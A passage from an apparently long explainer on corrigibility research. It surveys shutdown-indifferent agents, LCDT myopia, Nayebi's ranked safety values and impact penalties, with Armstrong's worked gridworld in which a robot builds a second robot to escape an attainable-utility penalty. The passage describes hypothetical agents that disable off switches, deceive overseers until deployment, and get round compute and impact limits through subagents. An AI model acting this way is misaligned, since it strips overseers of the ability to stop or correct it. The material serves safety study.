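| U_S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the machines that don't halt. They make the shutdown far worse, but the correction grows by the same amount and cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however large the damage. Before it observes the button, the agent acts as though it were certain that nobody will press it, so it won't give up anything for a feature that matters only after a press.

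The same false certainty leads it to build strange devices. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it builds a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because it plans as if the button won't be pressed, it then expects 10 units instead of 5. According to the paper, Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this problem but still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

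The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because an agent that maximises U_N until someone presses the button won't give up any U_N for the sake of its successors' behaviour. If it were instead instructed to preserve shutdown above everything else, it might spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility thoughts I* also finds that an indifferent agent doesn't create corrigible subagents, and connects this to the agent not caring, before people change its goals, what the new goals might be.

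Designers could penalize a planner for building agents without shutdown buttons, but Soares and colleagues rejected penalties of this kind because the penalized agent would still want the discouraged result and would look for ways around the wording. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A planner without wants has no motive to evade the penalty, but its search can lead to a similar problem. If it ranks plans by a score that includes the penalty, a plan to build something just outside the definition of "agent" avoids the penalty and ranks higher.

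### A satisficer that builds a maximiser

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Armstrong remarks in one sentence of *The subagent problem is really hard* that a satisficer can get a good enough result by creating a maximiser, an agent that gets as much of something as it can.

A planner might, for example, accept any plan that is expected to cure at least 1,000 patients. With invented numbers, it could go wrong like this:

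1. The planner goes through the possible plans in some order and compares each with the threshold.
2. One plan expands an existing clinic. It has a 95% chance of curing 1,200 patients and otherwise cures nobody, so the expected number is 1,140 and the plan passes.
3. Another plan launches a program that cures as many patients as it can. It has a 99% chance of curing two million, so the expected number is 1.98 million and this plan passes too.
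4. The planner returns whichever plan it reaches first. If it starts with the shortest plans, and someone can already rent a capable agent, the one-line instruction to launch that agent probably comes before the details of running a clinic.
5. Somebody launches the program. It has no threshold, so it carries on after the thousandth patient and keeps gathering whatever helps it to cure more. The planner has followed its rule throughout.

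Step 4 is the weak step. The threshold permits the maximiser but doesn't favour it, so a planner that happened to consider clinics first would return a plan for a clinic. Armstrong's remark is about what a satisficer *can* do. How often one would do it depends on the order of the search and on how common agent-building plans are among those that meet the threshold.

A planner that maximises a capped score is worse in this respect. Suppose each cured patient counts for one point up to 1,000 and for nothing after that. The clinic's expected score is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, and the program's is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The planner prefers the program, because the cap removes the reward for curing more than 1,000 patients but still rewards being surer of curing the first 1,000. The cap also doesn't penalise overshooting. Subtracting points for every patient above 1,000 would rule out the program that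 cures two million, but it could favour an agent that keeps recounting to make sure it has cured exactly 1,000, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

A satisficer that accepts the first plan with a 95% chance of success has less reason to build an agent than a planner that maximizes the chance of success. But if the satisficer's plan does include an agent, the threshold does not limit that agent.

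### Limits on computing

Armstrong's other main case is an instruction to achieve something using only a certain number of computer cycles. A planner could comply by creating a subagent that has the same goal but no such limit, as long as creating it stays within the planner's own limit. For example, a planner limited to a trillion cycles might use a billion of them to write a program, which then uses a billion trillion cycles on rented computers. Armstrong thinks limits on energy use fail in the same way, and that an oracle confined to one machine could stay there while it planned to create a copy elsewhere.

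The natural fix is to count whatever the subagents use as well, but that requires a definition of a subagent. *The subagent problem is really hard* asks whether a corporation is one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Armstrong's best attempt at a definition was a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, which would exclude a meteor on its way to Earth. But he saw that an AI would design its subagents not to be "reactive" in whatever sense the definition used.

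Some limits avoid the problem because they apply to a resource rather than a system. If the planner, the program and everything the program launches draw on one bank account with $50 in it, together they can't spend more than $50, and nobody has to decide which of them are agents. This works only while they have no other resources, so it fails if an agent can earn money or use somebody else's computers. Impact penalties are meant to limit effects on the world more generally, but a built agent can sometimes escape those too.

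### One answer, ten years of actions

The language model in the paperclip story is myopic by most standards, since each copy writes one answer and stops. But its answer is a script that keeps running after the copy stops. Similarly, a planner could spend a minute writing a program that then chooses experiments for ten years. The planner wouldn't have to look ten years ahead to write it, just as a person can write a loop that runs forever without thinking that far ahead.

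Myopia removes one reason for writing such a program. A planner that cares only about its present answer won't propose an agent to reach some aim of its own years later. It will still propose one if that answer does best now, perhaps because people who know about AI would write it or because the person who rates answers likes it. Ratings can also depend on the consequences that raters expect. If raters give the highest marks to plans they believe will cure the disease, a planner that cares only about today's mark still has a reason to offer whatever looks most likely to work in ten years.

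In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger tried to define myopia exactly. They started from causal decision theory, in which an agent uses a diagram of what causes what to choose the action with the best expected effects. In their version, "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent edits the diagram before it chooses. It finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link. It therefore chooses as though its actions could not affect what any other agent decides or what it will decide later.

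LCDT was meant to prevent deception. In one test case, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its behaviour, or in deployment, where nobody does. Misbehaving earns more reward in deployment, so an ordinary agent may behave well until there is a good chance that it has left training. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so it has no reason to wait and misbehaves at once, when people can catch it in training.

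Shimi and Hubinger found that LCDT agents see no point in rewriting themselves, because they cut the links from their current decisions to their later ones. They didn't work through the creation of a new agent, but their rule implies that the result depends on how the diagram represents the new program. If the diagram marks the program's choices as an agent's decisions, the LCDT agent expects those choices to be the same whatever it does now, so it sees nothing to gain from trying to influence them. If the diagram represents the program as a machine, the links remain, and launching it looks as useful as starting any other machine.

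So the protection depends on which things the diagram marks as agents. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent would be willing to deceive a human it modelled as a mechanism. They also accept that it could begin a long project, such as a paperclip factory, if it expects to continue the project later and no agent stands between the factory and the paperclips. A modern factory with an adaptive control program could be labelled an agent or a mechanism. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the system to label things as people do, because people tend to see agents where there are none, which would be a mistake on the safe side.

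LCDT also works badly for an adviser. An LCDT agent can't usefully ask someone to open a door, since it believes that the request won't change what they do. Similarly, a planner that gave advice for its effects would regard all plans as equally good, because every effect depends on a reader's decision, which it believes it can't influence. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using LCDT agents as imitators, which predict what a person would answer, possibly a person who can consult many copies of themselves. Such a planner has no motive to manipulate its reader. But if the person it imitates would recommend an autonomous research program, the planner will recommend one too.

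### Putting safe successors into the goal

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a 2024 post, drops successors from the 2015 paper's definition of corrigibility. It keeps only the second condition, that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. The post argues that this condition is "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't easily capture it, whereas designers can write most of the other conditions directly into the agent's goals.

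According to the post, creating an AI that nobody can stop would be a disaster, as would steering an asteroid 1,000 kilometres wide into the Earth or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. These are failures of *safe exploration*, which means avoiding drastic and irreversible actions while acting in a world one doesn't fully understand, rather than failures of corrigibility. If the agent's whole utility function favoured small, reversible outcomes, it would have a reason not to build an unstoppable successor, for the same reason that it wouldn't move the asteroid.

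The construction example shows how this could help an indifferent agent. The agent ignored the damage because it would occur only after someone pressed the button. If U_N itself subtracted 5 units for building machines that nobody can halt, those machines would score 95 and the ones that halt would score 99, so the agent would build the ones that halt. The penalty has to apply even when nobody presses the button, since that is the only case an indifferent agent considers.

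The post admits that nobody knows how to write such a utility function, and its author at first knew of no one working on it. A reader asked how a ranking of final states could rule out manipulation, since the state of the universe in 100 years might not show whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. The same difficulty applies to successors. An agent that nobody could have stopped for ten years, and that then switched itself off, might leave the world looking much as a well-behaved agent would. The asteroid comparison also makes the proposal look slightly better than it is, because an asteroid on a collision course is plainly dangerous from the start, while launching a program is a small act that people could reverse for the first few minutes.

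Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, takes the opposite approach and would make corrigibility the only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to help certain people, its *principals*, to understand, guide, modify and control it. This covers its design, goals and actions, and the consequences of those actions. If a principal tells it to maximise the company's profits, it asks about the timescale and the permitted methods, and promises that the principal can change or stop the objective at any time.

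An agent that values its principals' control would have a reason to build stoppable subagents, because its principals couldn't control a subagent that ignored them. It would also spend resources on making subagents stoppable, which the indifferent agent would not. Potham and Harms suspect that corrigibility may even reinforce itself, with a slightly corrigible model trying to become more so. They propose training methods and tests on models of increasing size but report no results, and they list preserving corrigibility through self-modification among their long-term aims.

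### Nayebi's ranked values

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has a theorem that covers agents which launch others. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single stream of reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment of a broad class. He replaces it with five separate utility terms in order of priority:

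1. waiting for human approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five terms. The safety terms are weighted so much more heavily than the task that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. In each round, the agent can act without permission, wait for permission or switch itself off. One possible action is "spawn", which starts a new agent.

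The theorem is for a fixed number of rounds, T. It allows for two kinds of error, because a real system would learn its values imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Let e₁ be the most by which the learned reward can differ from the intended reward in any round, and e₂ the most by which the agent's total reward can fall short of the best possible. Let γ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. The chance that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

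(e₂ + 4e₁/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get larger.

The bound is proportional to the errors, but it grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 1/3 and ten rounds, the last factor is 29,524, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. The gaps between the weights must also be larger than the greatest possible total from all later rounds. Nayebi says that the weights alone can ensure this only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and that designers must otherwise clip the rewards. His formula seems to require an even lower value. The later rounds count all four safety weights, each at least as large as the fourth, and the fourth must exceed twice their discounted total, so γ must be below 1/9. At that value, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of one now, which is a very short horizon for an agent in charge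 of a research project.

The most important assumption about successors is that every new agent inherits the five values exactly, which Nayebi builds into the definition of "spawn". The theorem therefore gives a bound for agents whose subagents share their values, but it doesn't prove that an agent would choose to pass those values on. The first term does provide a safeguard, because an agent that always waits for approval also waits before it launches anything, so a person sees each new agent first.

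Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can overwrite an agent's values, so that it no longer keeps the limits it inherited, no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, the proof constructs an agent that idles until that program finishes and then does something catastrophic. A general test of whether such agents are safe would also determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. So no test works for every agent a planner might propose. But people can still restrict the planner to agents they know how to check, and Nayebi shows that testing an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

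Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" in the 2025 text. In the published 2026 version he is more careful, saying that the results aren't a turnkey solution for current language models and that researchers still have to find ways to learn the five terms.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines Elliott Thornley's approach, POST-agency, in terms of the agent's preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete history of what happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one ten-day history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day history and a twenty-day one. It therefore has nothing to gain by postponing its shutdown, and it should choose at random among the available lengths.

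Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves from square to square. The agents collect coins and can step on buttons that make the game last longer. They are rewarded for making every game length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they can at whatever length occurs. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agents came close to the best possible result on both counts.

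This is evidence that training can remove a preference for staying on, but it concerns only the trained agent's own shutdown, in a game about coins and buttons. Whether that lack of preference would extend to subagents depends on how one measures a trajectory's length. If a trajectory ends when the original agent stops, a subagent that collects more coins in the same time improves every trajectory, so the agent has a reason to build it even if the subagent would resist being switched off. If a trajectory ends only when the last descendant stops, the agent also has no preference about how long its subagents run, but someone then has to identify the descendants, a problem Armstrong could not solve.

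### Planners with goals and planners without

An agent with goals has a reason to control its subagents. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates this with someone who only wants to bake a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. Fetching cocoa becomes a subgoal with limits that nobody has to state, such as not smashing the eggs on the way to the shop. Likewise, a chef who wants the whole restaurant to succeed will leave clean plates for the others and put the eggs where they can find them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that researchers can build an AI in which every goal has this restraint, including its top-level goal.

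One reader agreed that an agent wouldn't want to build "incorrigible limbs", since a part that pursued money too eagerly could ruin the purpose it was meant to serve. The reader didn't find this very reassuring, because what matters is whether people can build an AI that stays like a limb after it becomes much more powerful than they are.

A planner that wanted to cure a disease would have good reason to design a research program that reported its progress, kept to the subject and accepted the planner's corrections. These controls would keep the program in line with the planner's goal, but not necessarily with the limits people had placed on the planner. Armstrong observes that creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea for an AI, whatever that motivation is. A reply in the discussion adds that the most effective subagent for a restricted AI would be a superintelligent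 one with the same motives and none of the restrictions. A planner reliably passes on a limit only if it wants that limit for its own sake, as Harms's corrigible agent would, so a planner that wants nothing would not reliably pass on its limits.

A planner without goals has no reason to control the agents it builds, because it has no purpose they could work against. Ranking plans by their chance of curing a disease still rules out some bad agents. A program that is likely to switch from looking for a cure to collecting money is less likely to find one, so it ranks below a program that keeps looking. But an off switch, a budget or a closing date raises a program's rank only if it improves the chance of a cure. If an off switch lowers that chance at all, because somebody might press it by mistake, the same program without one ranks higher. The result is the same as in the example of the indifferent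 agent and its heavy machinery, but here it doesn't depend on any agent being indifferent.

If the person asking for a plan requires that any program in it obey shutdown commands, a planner without goals has no reason to resist, whereas an agent that wanted badly enough to find a cure for a disease might look for a way around the requirement. But the requirement is hard to word so that a strong search can't find a plan that meets its wording and not its intent.

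The two kinds of planner also differ after the launch, because only a planner that wanted a cure would have a reason to notice and step in if the program started to go wrong in its third year. A planner that wants nothing has finished its work, so unless somebody asks it another question, only the people who launched the program are left to watch it.

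## How a built agent can escape an impact penalty: a worked example

An impact penalty ought to be harder to escape than a cap on one system's reward or computing, because it depends on how the world changes and so should count the effects of anything the system builds. Whether it does depends on how designers measure the change. One of the best-studied measures is *attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner developed with two colleagues. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a small world in which a robot escapes the penalty by building a second robot.

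### The penalty

People who write reward functions leave things out, and an agent may do irreversible damage before anyone corrects the omission. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't break. But breaking equipment makes many other goals harder to reach, so an agent that preserves its ability to reach a range of them will probably leave the equipment alone without a list.

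The designers therefore supply some extra reward functions, which the agent doesn't pursue. Let Q_i(s, a) be how much of extra reward i the agent could collect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at reward i from there on. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + |Q_2(s, a) − Q_2(s, ∅)| + …,

with one term for each extra reward, and the agent maximises

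R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SCALE(s) is the total extra reward the agent could collect after doing nothing, and dividing by it normalizes the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that the formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. It penalizes gains, even though a more capable robot could presumably do more good, because a robot that expects someone to switch it off can raise its ability to do almost anything by hiding. A penalty on losses alone would leave it free to hide.

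Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny gridworlds, using randomly generated extra rewards. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The full version of the penalised agent got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. As few as five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that an agent able to reach one goal tends to be able to reach others.

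The result depended on what the agent compared its actions with. With an *inaction baseline*, the agent compares the present with a world where it had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the robot did nothing. Turner and colleagues preferred a *stepwise inaction baseline*, where the agent compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn.

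### Armstrong's two buttons

In Armstrong's world, a robot called A moves one square per turn. It gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on a blue button in the east. A short corridor leads there in nine turns, and a long winding one takes 28. Robots can pass through a door just west of the button only when going east. A can assemble a second robot, SA, with the same abilities, from three parts that lie next to A.

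There is also a red button, which supplies the one extra reward, R, that the penalty uses. R pays 1 the first time any robot stands on the red button. A's job is to reach the blue button while keeping its ability to reach the red one unchanged. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, so if A is d(s) turns away from the red button, and no second robot is closer, the most it can expect from R is

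V_A(s) = γ^d(s).

A starts eight turns away, so V_A begins at γ^8. Armstrong doesn't choose a value for γ. With γ = 0.9, V_A is 0.43 at the start and 0.9 when A stands next to the button.

The short corridor runs right past the red button. A's total score is its reward for the blue button minus ω times the impact penalty, so A won't take this corridor if ω is large.

### Building the second robot for nothing

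Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero on any turn when A does nothing, because A's action is then the same as the one it is compared with. If A can get SA built and then do nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever SA does. A could be penalized only on turns before SA starts moving.

A gets through them as follows:

1. It assembles SA on a neighbouring square but leaves off the legs. If A wanted to press the red button, its best course would still be to walk there itself, so V_A hasn't changed.
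2. It gives SA this program: "On your first two turns, do nothing. After that, do what you please."
3. It attaches the legs and switches SA on. V_A still hasn't changed, because A could set off for the red button at once, and a robot that waits two turns couldn't overtake it or get in its way.
4. A does nothing for the rest of the game. After two turns, SA is free.

"What you please" means whatever A programmed SA to do. The penalty never applies to SA's actions, and A never takes an action that changes its own V_A.

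The trouble seems to come from looking only one turn ahead. Turner and colleagues had already met a similar problem. In one of their examples, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two turns, and the only extra reward gives 1 for every turn it stays on. With their value of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one turn and *then* disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is 1, although the real difference between being on and off is 250. Their remedy was a *rollout*, in which the agent also imagines doing nothing for several turns after each option and compares the results.

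Armstrong found that rollouts help only if designers choose them carefully. Suppose the rollout imagines A following some policy other than standing still. A can program SA to protect V_A as long as A follows that policy and to do as it likes otherwise. The imagined future then looks harmless, but SA is free to do as it likes because A actually stands still. According to *(In)action rollouts*, an earlier post on the same problem, SA has almost no restrictions once it knows that A isn't following the assumed policy. But if the rollout imagines A doing nothing, SA can't tell the imagined case from the real one. SA's later behaviour then counts towards the penalty, and the comparison becomes in effect an inaction baseline that starts when A builds SA.

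### The long way round or a second robot

Under the inaction baseline, A can no longer cancel the penalty by standing still. Nothing happens in this world if A does nothing, so the comparison value is always γ^8. Counting only increases in ability for now, the penalty on each turn is

D = max(0, V_A(s) − γ^8).

It is zero as long as A stays at least eight turns away from the red button. The long corridor allows this even though the blue button is close to the red one on the map, partly because a robot that arrives by the corridor can't go back west through the one-way door.

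The table compares A's options for γ = 0.9 and ω = 1, assuming that A needs five turns to build SA and get it moving. Armstrong does not specify the number of turns.

| How the blue button gets pressed | Turns | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walks down the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | at least 0.99 |
| A walks down the long corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A builds SA, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

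Sending SA is better than the long walk whenever building it takes fewer than 19 turns. When SA passes the red button, it is one step away from it, but the penalty depends on how soon *A* could get the reward, and A is still eight turns away at its starting point. Building SA doesn't change V_A either, because SA waits until it sees that A isn't heading for the red button. SA only has to stay out of the way if A starts walking, so it doesn't need to know what A intends.

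Without the one-way door, the end of the long corridor is also within eight turns of the red button, so A is penalized there too. Building SA then brings a smaller penalty than any way for A to press the blue button itself.

One reader summarized the trick as building a subagent slightly worse than the builder at the extra goal, then releasing it.

The obvious fix is for the penalty to include SA's own ability to press the red button. Armstrong objects that this requires defining a subagent, which he had previously failed to do, and specifying what SA "could" do. The second requirement is a problem because A may have built something that can only go straight ahead, or even just pushed a boulder down the corridor, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Penalizing everybody's ability would avoid having to define a subagent, but it would give A a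 reason to stop people from getting better at things.

### Giving up control

The trick works only if A can't give SA orders. Suppose SA is just north of the red button and would go south if A told it to. A could then get the red button pressed in one turn, so V_A would be 0.9 and the penalty for that turn would be 0.47. SA would have to take the long corridor, just as A would.

Suppose a planner ranks plans for curing a disease by their chance of success, minus a penalty for any increase in what the person carrying out the plan could do. A research program that obeys the person makes them much more capable, so it receives a large penalty. A program that ignores them adds little to what they could do, so the planner ranks it higher. This is a problem for anyone who wants planners to recommend agents that people can supervise.

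Penalties on *losing* ability have the opposite effect. In another version of the world, there is only one set of legs, and A starts 15 turns from the red button. If A gives its legs to an independent SA, it can no longer reach the red button, so V_A drops from γ^15 to zero and A is penalized. A can avoid this only if SA will obey orders. It could then send SA past the red button to the blue one without a penalty, because it could have ordered SA onto the red button at any time.

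Turner's penalty counts changes in both directions, so SA has to satisfy both conditions. If A could have reached the red button in eight turns, SA must be able to get there on A's orders in eight turns, and no sooner. Armstrong compares this to a person who keeps little cash on them but carries a bank card. He thinks a capable agent could usually meet these conditions, though there are more of them when there are many extra rewards. The agent also doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero, because any useful action probably incurs some penalty anyway.

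### What still restrains the second robot

The inaction baseline still puts some limits on SA. If the red button lies in the short corridor, where every robot must cross it, SA has to take the long way round to avoid a penalty. Once SA sets off towards the button, A could collect R by simply waiting, so V_A rises as SA gets closer.

A must not become *able* to press the red button any sooner, but SA only has to avoid *pressing* it. Armstrong shows how much weaker SA's constraint is by changing the extra reward so that a robot gets it only by spending an odd number of turns on the red button. SA can then walk straight across the button without triggering the reward by pausing on it for one extra turn. A can't do this without a penalty, because the closer it gets, the sooner it *could* collect the reward.

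A rule against pressing the button might not be good enough, because people fear an agent gaining power, and the extra rewards are only a stand-in for that. This world has no power to gain, but Armstrong's earlier *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, adds some. Squares along a corridor permanently give a robot the ability to teleport, which is the only way to reach the red button. Under the penalty, A zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest such square, as its designers wanted. If A has the parts, it instead builds SA, which walks to the nearest square, becomes able to teleport anywhere and goes straight to the blue button.

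SA has the same goal as A here, including the penalty. But the penalty is about A's abilities, so SA has no reason to limit its own. This matters for Nayebi's theorem, which assumes that new agents inherit their builder's values. Nayebi's fourth safety value is a version of attainable utility preservation that works with an agent's beliefs. The inheritance assumption blocks Armstrong's trick only if the inherited penalty refers to the new agent's own abilities, and an exact copy of the builder's penalty might still refer to the builder's.

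### The same trick without a second robot

A doesn't need SA to escape the penalty. Suppose A can alter itself so that it can't turn while walking. It can then go straight down the short corridor, because it can never turn south to reach the red button. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent can escape it by restricting its own future actions. A subagent is a flexible way to impose such restrictions.

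He also describes an extreme version, in which SA encloses A in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The penalty still measures A. SA is in effect A with fewer restrictions, much like the maximiser that a satisficer may build.

### Which penalties fail

Armstrong compared *attainable utility preservation* with two other penalties. *Twenty billion questions*, from his earlier work, penalises changes in a very long list of facts about the world. *Relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for losing the ability to bring about possible states of the world.

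| Penalty | Can the agent build SA without triggering it? | Does SA defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Does SA defeat it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column is the same for all three because every stepwise penalty is zero when the agent stands still. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes the same point even for the twenty billion questions penalty, which doesn't refer to any particular agent. Under the inaction baseline, that penalty still applies because a broken vase changes the world no matter which robot broke it.

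Relative reachability does refer to the agent, but it penalises having too little ability. Let P be the most that A could achieve for some goal, given how SA would respond, and let P' be the most that A and SA could achieve if they both tried. P' can't be smaller than P, so if A keeps P high enough to avoid the penalty, P' is high enough too. A penalty on too much ability gives no such guarantee, since A can keep P low while P' becomes enormous. Armstrong regretted this, because people worried about powerful AI would rather have a reliable limit on too much ability.

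One critic thought that rollouts of doing nothing would still penalise the creation of SA, since they include whatever SA does later. For example, an extra reward for reaching any state other than the starting one would make a world containing SA look different. Armstrong replied, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that this would require identifying subagents in general, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty for building SA has to be larger than the penalties A would incur without it. The critic answered that designers need only identify the starting state, which is much easier.

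### Turner's reply

Turner accepted that the loophole was real. Commenting on the *Appendix*, he said the main open challenge in measuring impact is that an agent can make its measured power stop tracking its actual power. He published a new version of the penalty three days after Armstrong's illustrated post.

His main change was to drop the extra rewards and use the agent's own reward, R, in the penalty. An agent usually gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so Turner proposed to penalise it for becoming better able to reach that goal. Let V_R(s) be the most the agent can expect to earn from its task from situation s onwards. The penalty becomes

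λ × max(0, V_R after a − V_R after ∅) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)).

The numerator compares the agent's prospects after acting with its prospects after waiting for a turn. It leaves out the reward the agent earns immediately, so doing the job isn't penalised. It also ignores losses, so the agent isn't penalised for using up a reward that is available only once. The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting a turn. Turner chose it so that the penalty wouldn't fade as the agent became more capable.

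In Armstrong's world, the red button failed as a safeguard because A could improve its chances at the blue button while its measured ability at the red one stayed the same. Basing the penalty on A's ability to achieve its own goal blocks this escape, since there is no separate measure to keep constant. A subagent could cancel the penalty only by keeping A from getting better at its task, and Turner asks why A would build such a subagent.

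The new penalty still has a gap, which another researcher found first and Armstrong developed. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so A can be penalized only while building SA, and A can program SA to avoid that too. If A finishes SA on turn 5, SA holds A back for one turn and starts work on turn 6. If A pauses and finishes on turn 6, SA starts at once. The work begins on turn 6 in both cases, so at every stage continuing to build looks no better than pausing, and the penalty is zero. Turner agreed that the underlying problem was the agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions. He expected a better design to solve it, since researchers had fixed earlier problems that had seemed fatal.

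Turner tested the new version only in the off-switch world, where it left the switch alone if λ was above 0.125. The simplest earlier version needed a λ above 1 to do the same, which also stopped it from completing any task that ended the game. One critic pointed out that the new penalty no longer protects anything except the balance of power. An AI that designs viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Turner replied that he was targeting superintelligent systems that seek power, and granted that critics had good arguments against his equations.

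Another critic doubted that the idea made sense, because an agent pursues a goal over time largely by becoming better able to reach it. Turner offered the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. The critic asked whether repairing a broken machine or making people work longer hours would count as increasing capacity, and what it could mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner said these were good questions but put off answering them.

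## Proposals for keeping agent-building plans out of a planner's output

An impact penalty is meant to rank agent-building plans lower, but it doesn't remove them from the ranking. Researchers have also looked for ways to stop such plans from reaching the user at all, and the most direct is to forbid them.

### Banning plans that build agents

A ban would remove every agent-building plan from Π, the set of plans that the planner ranks, and the planner would return the best of the rest. Whoever writes the ban must first define an agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asked whether a firm, an employee or scattered pieces of code would count. His other cases include a person whom the AI has seduced, an idea that spreads through the population and steers what people do, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which might be conceptual art or a slow computer. The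 boulder from his later robot world poses the opposite problem, because it could do a second robot's job without making any decisions.

A ban on agent-building plans forbids too much if it defines an agent as anything that chooses actions over time for their effect on a goal. That definition includes employees, so the planner could not recommend hiring a research director, and almost every ordinary plan to cure a disease involves hiring somebody. A narrow definition leaves gaps. If the ban covers only programs that call a language model, the planner can still recommend a contract with a company that runs such programs.

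Small gaps in a checker matter a great deal when the planner considers many plans. Suppose a checker deletes 99 of every 100 agent-building plans. If agent-building plans score higher than others, the best plan left on a long list will probably be one the checker missed.

Developers could instead test a proposed program's behaviour by running it in a simulation on two different sets of laboratory results and rejecting it if its actions differ. This would rule out the research program, but also the harmless program that reschedules a laboratory's deliveries. And a program that ignored all results for its first month would pass any week-long test.

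One reader of Armstrong's post thought it would be easier to ban the creation of another superintelligence than to ban every subagent. That is a more sensible target, since it would still allow harmless subagents like the delivery program. But the paperclip script was a few lines of code that called an existing model, so a plan can be dangerous without creating anything very intelligent.

A list of permitted actions avoids the need for a definition. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI systems, mentions an AI that manages a data centre's workload and may take any action within a safe range. Similarly, a planner that may only put existing clinical trials in order can't recommend a program. It still has many options, because 12 trials have 479,001,600 possible orders. Farquhar and colleagues object that such lists work only where people know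 which actions are risky and where there are few ways to reach any given result. Many useful questions meet both conditions, but a request for the plan most likely to cure a disease doesn't, since the best plan may use an action that nobody thought to list.

### Having people read the plans

Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested programming the AI to ask permission before it does anything new. For a planner, this means a person would read each plan and reject any that involve building an agent. But people may not be able to judge plans much cleverer than their own.

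Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. When the program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. In Go, the rules determine who has won, but a baffling step in a plan to cure a disease might be brilliant or might rank highly only because the score is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can reliably tell which.

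A reviewer can spot an agent-building plan without judging whether it will work. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the owner needs only a few moments to see that the paperclip script would try out unspecified strategies, which is reason enough to refuse it. This is much easier than judging a move in Go. Spotting an agent is harder when it is inside a product. A plan to install laboratory software may launch an agent, and the reviewer would have to know the software to notice.

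The other worry is the number of plans. Suppose a planner ranks 1,000 plans, and the top 50 all launch agents. A reviewer reads down from the top and overlooks the agent in one plan out of every 20. If these oversights are independent, the chance that the reviewer approves an agent-building plan before reaching an ordinary one is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A reviewer who stops after three plans has only a 14% chance of approving one, so changing the question after a few rejections is safer than asking for more plans.

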